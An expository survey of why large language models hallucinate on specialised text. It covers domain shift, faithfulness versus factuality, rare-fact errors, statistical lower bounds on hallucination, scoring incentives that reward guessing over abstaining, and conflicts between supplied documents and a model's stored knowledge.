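# Domain shift and hallucination in large language models applied to specialised text

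## What domain shift and hallucination are

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train them on large collections of mostly general text, such as web pages, encyclopedias, books and news, and people then use them on specialised text, such as hospital notes, statutes, company filings and research papers. A *domain* is a body of text with its own subject matter, vocabulary and conventions. *Domain shift* is a difference between the distribution of a model's training text and that of the text people use it on. *Hallucination* usually means output that is false, or that a document in the prompt does not support. The evidence that domain shift causes hallucination is much stronger when models answer questions without a source document than when they summarise one.

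### How a language model produces text

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the step with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The formula, known as the softmax, is

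p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

where u is the score and τ is a setting called the temperature, here equal to 1. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text. Whatever the model has already written is therefore part of the input for what follows, and a wrong name early in an answer can shape the rest of it.

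Lowering the temperature makes the model sample the most likely tokens more often. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 to 0.95, while at τ = 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities. A low temperature keeps improbable words out of the text, but it doesn't help when the most probable continuation is wrong.

The probabilities come from training. In *pretraining*, the model predicts each next token in a very large corpus, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, the loss would be about 0.82 if the next word were "all" and about 2.5 if it were "that". Facts enter the weights as a by-product, since a model that has stored the name Virginia Woolf will better predict the end of a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's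 Own*. Researchers call this stored information the model's *parametric knowledge*. A false sentence in the corpus contributes to the loss in the same way as a true one, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that nothing in the procedure enforces truth.

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Developers therefore add *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model on prompts paired with desired responses, such as a question with its answer or an article with its summary. The model still learns to predict the next token, but with a small fraction of the data and cost of pretraining (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*). Usually, people then mark which of two answers they prefer, and the model is trained further towards the preferred kind.

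In *continued pretraining*, developers train a finished model further on a large body of unlabelled text from one domain, such as medical journals, as though that text came at the end of the original corpus. This gives the model more practice at predicting how people in the field write, but includes no examples of how to respond to a request. Many writers also call this "fine-tuning". *Domain adaptation* means any method of fitting a general model to a specialised domain, including *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software fetches relevant documents and places them in the prompt before the model writes.

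Continued pretraining most directly changes how well a model guesses words in a given kind of text, as an early test in *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) shows. The test used RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one and that had learned from 160 gigabytes of general text. Further training on 2.68 million biomedical papers lowered its loss on biomedical documents outside the training set from 1.32 to 0.99, meaning that it guessed their masked words better. Further training on news articles instead, a kind of text already present in the original corpus, slightly raised the loss on news, from 1.08 to 1.16. The model trained on biomedical papers also got better at sorting biomedical text into categories, but neither improvement shows whether what a model writes is true.

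### Domain shift

In statistics, domain shift means that the joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs x and correct outputs y differs between training and use. Since p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), the difference can arise in either factor. If p(x) changes, the inputs look different but the rule for a correct output stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. If p(y | x) changes, the same input calls for a different output, which is concept shift. A hospital that moves a summariser from cardiology letters to oncology letters has mostly changed p(x). If it keeps the cardiology letters but now wants summaries for patients instead of for other doctors, it has changed p(y | x), because the same letters need different summaries.

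In practice, a change of domain tends to mix the two, which is why *DomainSum* (Yuan and Zhang, 2024) defines domain shift in summarisation over pairs of documents and summaries rather than documents alone. It distinguishes three levels of shift, from coarsest to finest: between genres (news, research papers, social media posts, dialogues, how-to guides), between publishers within one genre, and between topics within one publisher.

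The vocabulary of a specialised document can differ from that of a model's training text. Gururangan and colleagues compared the 10,000 most frequent words in several domains with those in text resembling RoBERTa's training corpus. News and product reviews overlapped strongly with it, while biomedical and computer science papers overlapped much less. In a similar comparison, Yuan and Zhang found that different news publishers shared more than 75% of their frequent words, whereas different genres mostly shared less than 60%.

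Vocabulary is the easiest difference between domains to measure, but probably not the most important. A model may handle every word in a sentence about a rare disease yet have stored almost no information about the disease. A statute may use ordinary English but depend on genre conventions, such as a definitions clause that gives a common word a special meaning in a provision forty pages later.

What counts as a good summary also differs between domains. In the collections that Yuan and Zhang analysed, summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles stayed closest to the original wording, summaries of PubMed papers were the longest and used the most new wording, and summaries of Reddit posts compressed the most. A model that has learned to summarise in one of these ways will do the same elsewhere. Hua and Wang (2017), in *A Pilot Study of Domain Adaptation Effect for Neural Abstractive Summarization*,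 found this in a much smaller and older kind of network, trained on news stories and tested on opinion pieces. The network could still pick out the important content, but it needed opinion pieces in its training data to capture their style.

None of these boundaries is sharp. Gururangan and colleagues found that even reviews and news shared only about 40% of their frequent words, yet some reviews and news articles read almost alike. A general model's training data also includes specialised text. The Pile, a public training corpus that Jurafsky and Martin describe, contains PubMed papers and patents alongside web pages and books. So domain shift is a matter of degree, and it depends on the model as much as on the document.

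### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

Afzal, Vladika and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome Them*, give the example of a document that mentions a 2020 earthquake. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contains an *intrinsic error*, a statement that contradicts or misrepresents the source. A summary that adds a flood the document never mentions contains an *extrinsic error*, a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

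A statement with either label may be true or false. A flood may have followed the earthquake even though the document doesn't mention one. If the document has the year wrong, the summary that says 2015 could be correct despite misreporting its source, and a summary that copied 2020 would report the source accurately but give the wrong year. Two more terms are therefore needed. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the supplied source, and *factuality* is agreement with the world, whatever the source contains. Faithfulness is close to what logicians call *entailment*, in which one text, if true, makes another true, so a paraphrase or a safe inference counts as faithful.

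The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors in summaries goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article was about the contest for mayor of London. A system made an intrinsic error by describing Sadiq Khan, a likely candidate in the article, as a former mayor. Another system made an extrinsic error by adding that the election was in 2016, which was correct but not stated in the article.

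Researchers disagree about whether such an addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues held that a summariser may draw on background knowledge, as a human sports reporter would, if the result is true and makes a better summary, but they acknowledged that the field had no consensus. Their annotators found more than 90% of the extrinsic additions to be wrong, though the systems were those of 2020. In specialised work, even correct additions are harder to justify. Someone who reads a summary of a patient's notes wants to know what is in the notes. If the summary adds a drug that is standard for the condition but absent from the record, the reader could think it was prescribed. Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, leave the question open by separating extrinsic errors that are true, false, or no longer true, such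 as the name of a former president.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word "hallucination" from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence, through summarisation, to its present loose use for almost any fluent falsehood. In their example, a prompt places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. If a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, a summarisation researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might call it correct.

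Recent surveys mostly specify types of hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides it into a factuality type, which conflicts with world knowledge, and a faithfulness type. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use the same division but extend faithfulness to include failures to follow instructions, such as writing a full paragraph when the user wanted one sentence. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, also include logical contradiction, which makes the term broad enough to cover nearly every way a model can be wrong.

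Liu and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to state their assumptions: what serves as the reference for truth, how much of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The evaluator then splits the output into *atomic claims*, single checkable statements, and marks each as true, false or unknown. One false claim makes the output a hallucination. The assumptions can therefore change the result when a claim could be marked either false or unknown. An evaluator who regards the document as a complete account of events will mark the flood sentence false, while one who does not may mark it unknown and not count it as a hallucination.

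A second source of confusion is that "extrinsic" has acquired another meaning. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) want to separate hallucination from factuality altogether, and they apply "extrinsic" to output that is inconsistent with the model's *training data*. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks after the 2024 Paris games where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The answer "Tokyo" is false, but it matches the training data, so under this definition it is not a hallucination. Such an answer can still mislead a user, such as a lawyer who is told that a repealed statute is in force. The definition is useful to developers because outdated knowledge and invention need different fixes, but it is hard to apply because one has to know what was in the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026)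 raises this problem for the common question-answering tests, where it has generally not been established that a model could have learned all the answers from its pretraining text.

Even with an agreed definition of hallucination, the *hallucination rate* depends on the unit counted. If one sentence in a ten-sentence summary contains a hallucination, the rate is 100% when counted by summary and 10% when counted by sentence.

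### Answering from memory and writing from a document

Afzal and colleagues identified three obstacles to summarising specialised documents: hallucination, domain shift, and the memory that models of the time needed for long inputs, which grew with the square of the input's length. They wrote that general models perform worse on specialised text because it contains words and concepts that were missing from pretraining, and that the models often hallucinate because they lack domain knowledge.

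Afzal and colleagues offer no experiment for this, and "missing" is too strong for current models. Training corpora include a good deal of specialised text, and a model can build an unknown word from smaller tokens. Jurafsky and Martin say more cautiously that a domain may not have appeared *sufficiently* in the training data. The argument is also in tension with Afzal and colleagues' claim, elsewhere in the same paper, that most hallucinations in summaries come from models adding facts learned during training. If that is the main cause, a model that knows little about a subject has less to add, and its summaries of unfamiliar documents might contain fewer hallucinations of this kind.

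Separating two tasks removes much of the difficulty. In the first, *closed-book generation*, the model has no document and answers from parametric knowledge. For example, a pharmacist might ask, without supplying any reference text, for the maximum daily dose of a rarely prescribed drug in a patient with kidney failure. If the training data hardly mentioned the drug, the model still computes a probability for every possible next token, and the dose it produces looks like any other dose. Bang and colleagues list unseen or limited knowledge among the sources of invented content. They regard *abstention*, declining to answer, as the proper response to such a question, though the pharmacist would still not have the correct dose.

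In *source-grounded generation*, the model writes from a document in the prompt. For example, a legislative aide pastes in a bill on water rights and asks for a summary. The bill contains the effective date and the penalties, so it matters little whether the model has learned anything about that state's water law, provided it represents the bill correctly and adds nothing. Typical failures would be a wrong date or a penalty taken from another statute. Retrieval-augmented generation has the same form, but the model can end up relying on memory if the search returns the wrong documents.

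Unfamiliar subjects clearly make errors more likely in closed-book answers. The findings are mixed for source-grounded writing, where summaries of specialised documents are not always worse than summaries of news.

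## Why models invent facts about subjects they have rarely seen

### Rare facts and wrong answers

A model that answers without a document has only its parametric knowledge, and the fewer training documents mention a fact, the less likely the model is to get it right. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They took questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia with known answers, and searched the training corpora of several open models for documents that named both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when its corpus held around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it held around 10,000.

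The count of relevant documents is rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. On a second collection of questions, people who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best where relevant documents were fewest, the reverse of the pattern in models. This is evidence against a more serious worry, that obscure questions may be harder in themselves.

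Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether having fewer relevant documents in the training data makes a model less accurate. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web corpus, then trained it again from scratch after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions for which many documents had been deleted. Both versions did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with. The smaller corpus also meant shorter training, but that alone would not easily explain why accuracy fell most where the most documents had been deleted.

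Switching to another general corpus would probably not help much. Across five widely used corpora, questions with many relevant documents in one corpus nearly always had many in the others (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97).

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar pattern in American case law. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts and asked four chat models from 2023 which court decided each case, who wrote the opinion, and whether it affirmed or reversed the lower court. On questions with a known answer, the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. With all models and tasks pooled, errors were least common for the Supreme Court, more common for the courts of appeals, and most common for the district courts.

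The ranking of courts is weaker evidence than it looks. When asked to name the court, GPT-4 was wrong in 0% of Supreme Court cases, 49% of appeals cases and 83% of district cases. But the prompt included the case's citation, which reveals the level of the court and leaves one possible answer for the Supreme Court, 13 for the courts of appeals and 94 for the district courts. A model that guessed at random among these would produce the same ranking. When GPT-4 had to supply the citation instead, with a few worked examples in the prompt, the ranking reversed, with error rates of 69% for the Supreme Court, 47% for the courts of appeals and 27% for the district courts.

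A comparison within the Supreme Court avoids this problem, because the possible answers stay the same. Three of the four models made markedly fewer errors on roughly the top tenth of cases, ranked by their place in the citation network. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest cases. Dahl and colleagues did not count how often cases appeared in the training text, so legal importance is only a stand-in for frequency, and sometimes a poor one. Among the federal circuits, the models did worst on the District of Columbia Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential.

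### A statistical floor under the error rate

When a model has failed to learn a rare fact, it gives a false answer rather than no answer partly for statistical reasons. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that pretraining pushes a model towards inventing arbitrary facts even if every sentence in the training text is true. Arbitrary facts are those that nobody can work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. The proof does not cover arithmetic or anything else that follows from a rule.

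The argument depends on *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to statements. A model is calibrated if, at every level of probability, the statements it produces with roughly that probability occur in real text with the same probability on average.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining tends to produce a weaker form of calibration. If the total probability a model gives to its more probable statements is too high or too low, scaling all of those probabilities down or up would lower the training loss. A model whose loss has reached a minimum should therefore have little of this mismatch left.

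Suppose a training corpus contains 1,000 statements about rare diseases, each giving one fact, and 300 of them give a fact found in no other statement. If we remove one statement at random, the chance that its fact is missing from the remaining 999 is 30%. A new statement from the same kind of text is in nearly the same position as the one removed, so the chance that it gives a fact absent from the corpus is also about 30%. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

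About 30% of new text consists of statements that are not in the training text. A model that only repeated facts from its training text would give these statements zero probability and be badly calibrated. To be calibrated, it must put about 30% of its probability on statements it has not seen. Nothing in the corpus indicates which of these are true. Nearly all of the 30% goes to falsehoods because they far outnumber the true statements, just as there are 364 wrong dates for each person's birthday.

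In Kalai and Vempala's simplest version, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ S/n − miscalibration − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

Here S is the number of facts that appear exactly once, n the number of training documents, F the number of true facts and H the number of plausible falsehoods. The 300 is a constant from the proof, unrelated to the example. Because n counts repeats, a corpus of 1,000 *distinct* facts, of which 300 appeared once and 700 appeared ten times each, would contain 7,300 statements, and S/n would be only about 4%.

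Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". Their version is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ is the miscalibration.

The square-root terms allow for chance and are large in a small corpus. For 1,000 statements, 7/√n is about 0.22, which cuts the guaranteed minimum from 30% to about 8%. In the later formula, the allowance is about 2.4, which leaves no guaranteed minimum. The table gives the guaranteed minimum when 30% of statements are unique, the model is perfectly calibrated and plausible falsehoods are unlimited.

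| Training statements | Kalai and Vempala | Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9% | none |
| 1 million | 29.3% | 18.2% |
| 1 billion | 30.0% | 29.5% |

Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model can keep its error rate at or below s, apart from a small allowance for chance. So for a large corpus, 30% is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on facts of this kind.

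Their more general theorem relates a model's error rate when writing to its error rate when classifying statements as true or false. In the classification test, half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and the model accepts any statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Apart from small corrections, its error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate on this test. In the rare-disease example, the model accepts the facts in the corpus and rejects everything else. It wrongly rejects 30% of the true statements, which is 15% of the whole test, and doubling that gives 30% again.

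Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that the training text contains no falsehoods, that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, and that no statement unseen in training is more likely to be true than any other. Real corpora contain errors, but these should only raise the hallucination rate. The last assumption is the most doubtful for specialised subjects, because medicine and law contain many patterns. For example, drugs of the same class share side effects, so a model that has learned the pattern can guess well about a drug that rarely appears in its training text.

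The last assumption also has two parts: unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and they are equally common on average in real text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that with the first part alone, the guarantee weakens as the corpus grows and disappears once the corpus is large relative to the number of unseen candidates. Adding the second part removes this dependence on corpus size.

The theorems assume that people use a model on the same kind of text it learned from, so they do not cover domain shift in the strict sense. They still matter for specialised subjects because the minimum error rate applies separately to each type of fact, and it is higher in a field where more of the facts appear only once in the training text. If specialists also ask about rare facts more often than the training text mentions them, the model will make more errors for them than it does on average. Kalai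 and colleagues also list prompts unlike the training text as a cause of error, but they do not analyse it formally.

The statistical floor explains only some invented facts. Kalai and Vempala observe that published articles usually appear many times in a web corpus, in reference lists, indexes and their authors' CVs, so the floor does not require models to invent references, yet models have done so. Similarly, BLOOM incorrectly answered about three quarters of the questions for which its corpus held around ten documents counted as relevant, well above the single mention that the theorem concerns. Some of those documents were not in fact relevant, but a model may also fail to store facts that appear several times in its training data, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one reason.

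### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would never state a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful program, with a database of answers and a calculator, which answers what it can and otherwise says that it doesn't know. Such systems are consistent with the theorem because they are not calibrated to their training text. Suppose the rare-disease model says "I don't know" whenever a question concerns a fact it has not seen, although the training text always gave an answer. About 30% of its replies are then "I don't know", which the training text never used in that position. Its miscalibration is therefore about 0.3, and subtracting this from the 30% floor leaves a floor of about zero.

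Kalai and Vempala's result applies to models that have only been pretrained. Later training can reduce falsehoods by making a model less well calibrated. Dahl and colleagues cite Kalai and Vempala to support the view that hallucinations will probably persist, but Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject that reading.

Yet models often guess even after that later training. One reason is that the text they learn from rarely shows anyone abstaining, since people who don't know a birthday seldom write a sentence saying so. Kalai and colleagues put more weight on how developers test models. If a correct answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. A developer who tunes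 a model to do well on such tests is rewarding it for guessing.

To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. This is an argument about incentives, and they did not train models with and without this penalty to compare them.

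The form of a prompt can also affect how often a model invents facts. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, it gave a false one in 0.1% of cases. When they put a few example questions and responses before the request, the rate rose to 64%. They counted abstentions as correct, so the examples probably led GPT-4 to give quotations where it had previously declined.

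### What a model falls back on

A model that guesses still has to produce some particular answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that fine-tuning determines what kind. Some of the examples in fine-tuning concern things that the model learned about in pretraining, and it can connect those questions with their answers. Others concern things it never learned. It can't easily get these right one by one, but it can still lower its average loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

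P_unf = arg min over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. L is the loss, and sᵢ is the target answer for example i or, in reinforcement learning, the rule that rewards answers to it. P, the blind guess, is a probability distribution over answers that must be the same for every question. In supervised fine-tuning, the best P matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that a model drifts towards this distribution as questions become less familiar.

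Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. They used the pretrained model to measure how familiar each question was. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted the wrong ones. For MMLU, they used the probability that the model gave to the correct option.

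In one MMLU experiment, the correct answers in the fine-tuning data were spread evenly over the options A to D. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter. In a second experiment, the answers to unfamiliar fine-tuning examples were always B or C, equally often. On unfamiliar test questions, this model's probabilities approached 50% for B and 50% for C, whatever the right answer was. On familiar questions, both models favoured the correct letter.

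The TriviaQA experiment compared models trained on three sets of target answers. The first model, trained on the true answer to every question, gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second, trained with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar examples, increasingly gave that reply instead. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to examples at random, and how often it abstained did not vary with familiarity. The models' behaviour therefore depended on which training questions had "I don't know" as their answer, as well as how many.

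Kang and colleagues found the same with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. One scheme gave +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and −3 for abstaining. A random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. The other scheme changed only the reward for abstaining, from −3 to 0. This made guessing worse than abstaining, and the model increasingly abstained. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 60%, so it works like the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues later proposed.

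These experiments used one small model and short answers, with test questions from the same collections as the fine-tuning data. But they show that developers can change how the model responds to unfamiliar questions without teaching it new facts. Teaching it new facts by fine-tuning has side effects, discussed later under specialised training.

Blind guessing may also explain why invented answers look so plausible. In Dahl and colleagues' study, each model named certain judges too often. Llama 2 credited Justice Story with far too many Supreme Court opinions, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice McLean. A model that answers based on the type of question more than the particular case would make errors like these, although the study did not examine the models' fine-tuning data.

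### Internal signals of a known or unknown name

A model can abstain on the right questions only if its internal activity differs between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a difference using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment. Each component is a direction in the space of the model's internal states. Some components were active when the prompt named an athlete or film that the model could recall facts about, and others when it named one that the model could not recall facts about.

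When the researchers manipulated these directions, a chat model's tendency to refuse to answer changed. They had trained the autoencoders on the base model, so they suggest that chat fine-tuning made use of an existing mechanism. The directions also disrupted a later step in which parts of the network normally carry information about the named entity to the position where the model produces its next word.

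This fits Kang and colleagues' results, since a model with an internal signal for unfamiliar names only has to learn which response goes with it. But a model can recognise a name without having learned a particular fact about it. It may have been trained on a lot of text about a drug but none about its dose in kidney failure, and a signal tied to the drug's name would not detect that gap. All four chat models that Dahl and colleagues tested on legal questions were more confident than their accuracy justified, and GPT-4, the most accurate, was more overconfident than GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2.

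### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test that scores knowledge and guessing separately. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, runs it on new models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. The questions call for short, exact answers that probably only an expert would know. One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

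The test's *hallucination rate* has an unusual denominator. If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains a times, then

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 200 wrong and declines 200 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only 20% of its responses are false. The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, is 100 · (c − i)/(c + p + i + a), where c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct answers, partially correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. A wrong answer therefore cancels a right one, and abstaining counts as zero.

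In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero on the index, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered only about 22% wrongly. Among models with published weights, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

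The leading model depended on the field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. These rankings compare models within a field and do not establish that models invent more facts in law than in health, because Jackson and colleagues selected questions for difficulty, and a field's average depends on how hard its questions are.

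Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem of missing knowledge. From the trend among the 2022 BLOOM models, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people on rare facts (their introduction gives 10¹⁵). The later AA-Omniscience scores can't confirm or refute this estimate, because the benchmark uses different questions and developers rarely publish the size of leading models.

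Models can guess less often without losing knowledge. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. A low rate alone does not indicate knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

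A model that answers more questions correctly is not always the better choice, either. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a cautious model answers 60 correctly and 4 wrongly, a bolder one answers 65 correctly and 14 wrongly, and both decline the rest. The bolder model has a hallucination rate of 40%, compared with 10% for the cautious one, and an index of 51, compared with 56. A lawyer or pharmacist who can look up whatever the model declines to answer would be safer with the cautious one.

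## Why summaries go wrong when the source text is supplied

A model has much less need to guess when the answer is in its prompt. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models questions with and without a document containing the answer. With the document, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 9% to 97% on questions about recent news, and from 58% to 86% on questions about drug doses. Missing knowledge can't explain the remaining errors, because the facts were in the prompt.

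Unfamiliar content is an obvious possible cause of hallucination, but researchers sometimes assume its effect without testing it. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, expected hallucinations in summaries of eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology because they assumed the abstracts were outside the models' knowledge. They had no familiar abstracts for comparison, and seven of the eight papers dated from 2022 or earlier, so the models may well have been trained on them.

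Experiments most directly support two of the more specific possible causes: competition between the source text and what the model learned in training, and errors that build on earlier errors. The evidence is less direct for misread terms and for bad habits learned from reference summaries. Researchers have measured how often models overstate research findings, but the reasons are still conjecture.

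### Competition from stored expectations

Suppose a doctor's note lists a patient's dose as 2.5 mg of a drug that most patients take at 5 mg. A model summarising the note is about to write the dose. If we treat each dose as a single token, the model's probabilities for the next token might be as follows.

| Next token | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 5 mg | 0.50 | 0.60 |
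| anything else | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The note has made 2.5 mg four and a half times as probable, but 5 mg is still slightly more probable. A model that always picks the most probable token will write 5 mg, which is an intrinsic error.

Wu and colleagues recorded a similar case with olanzapine, an antipsychotic. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose for agitation as 20 mg. The reference page listed 30 mg, and with that page in the prompt GPT-4o correctly answered 30. When the researchers changed the figure on the page to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45, but when they changed it to 12 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 again.

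Across all 1,294 questions, when a model's own answer was wrong and the document's was correct, the six models kept their own answer in only 4% to 7% of cases. They were less likely to follow a document when they had given their own answer a high probability, and when the document's value was far from the true one. A model is therefore most likely to replace details such as an unusual but correct dose of a well-known drug.

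Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, studied the same conflict in 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland was London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised answer was also more common for countries that people write about often, although this pattern disappeared in the largest model.

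Rewording the question could shift the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, even with the same model and the same false statement. Training after pretraining made memorised answers less common in one family of models and more common in another. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between context and memory is not a stable property of a model, so a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

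This sensitivity helps explain why earlier studies disagree. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study, in which models kept the memorised answer 47% of the time, with a later one in which they followed the prompt 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped a single name in a passage, while the later one used fluent text written to support the new answer. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made the answer in the prompt more probable in every model they tested. Most documents people want summarised are also coherent, so models should be more likely to follow the source.

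In medicine, recent models can follow the source even when it is absurd. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 clinical questions, each with reports of the trials needed to answer it. They replaced the treatment throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly drew the conclusion that the altered trials supported. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, the share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average.

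The overall conclusions of those answers were faithful to the source, but the conflict could still lead a model to invent a detail. One model, given a trial of a SIM card, suggested that the term might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. The trial reports also named the false treatment many times, whereas a clinical note may state an unusual dose only once.

The kind of fact and the kind of task also matter. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least able to change a model's answer when the fact was disputed or changed over time, and that this was a better predictor than the subject's popularity. If the same is true of summaries, those of amended statutes and revised treatment guidelines would be particularly prone to error.

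*Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the prompt and a model's stored knowledge had little effect on tasks that need little of that knowledge, which would include copying a dose into a summary. Reasoning from a surprising fact is harder. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level of chance, when the premises in the prompt contradicted what the models had learned.

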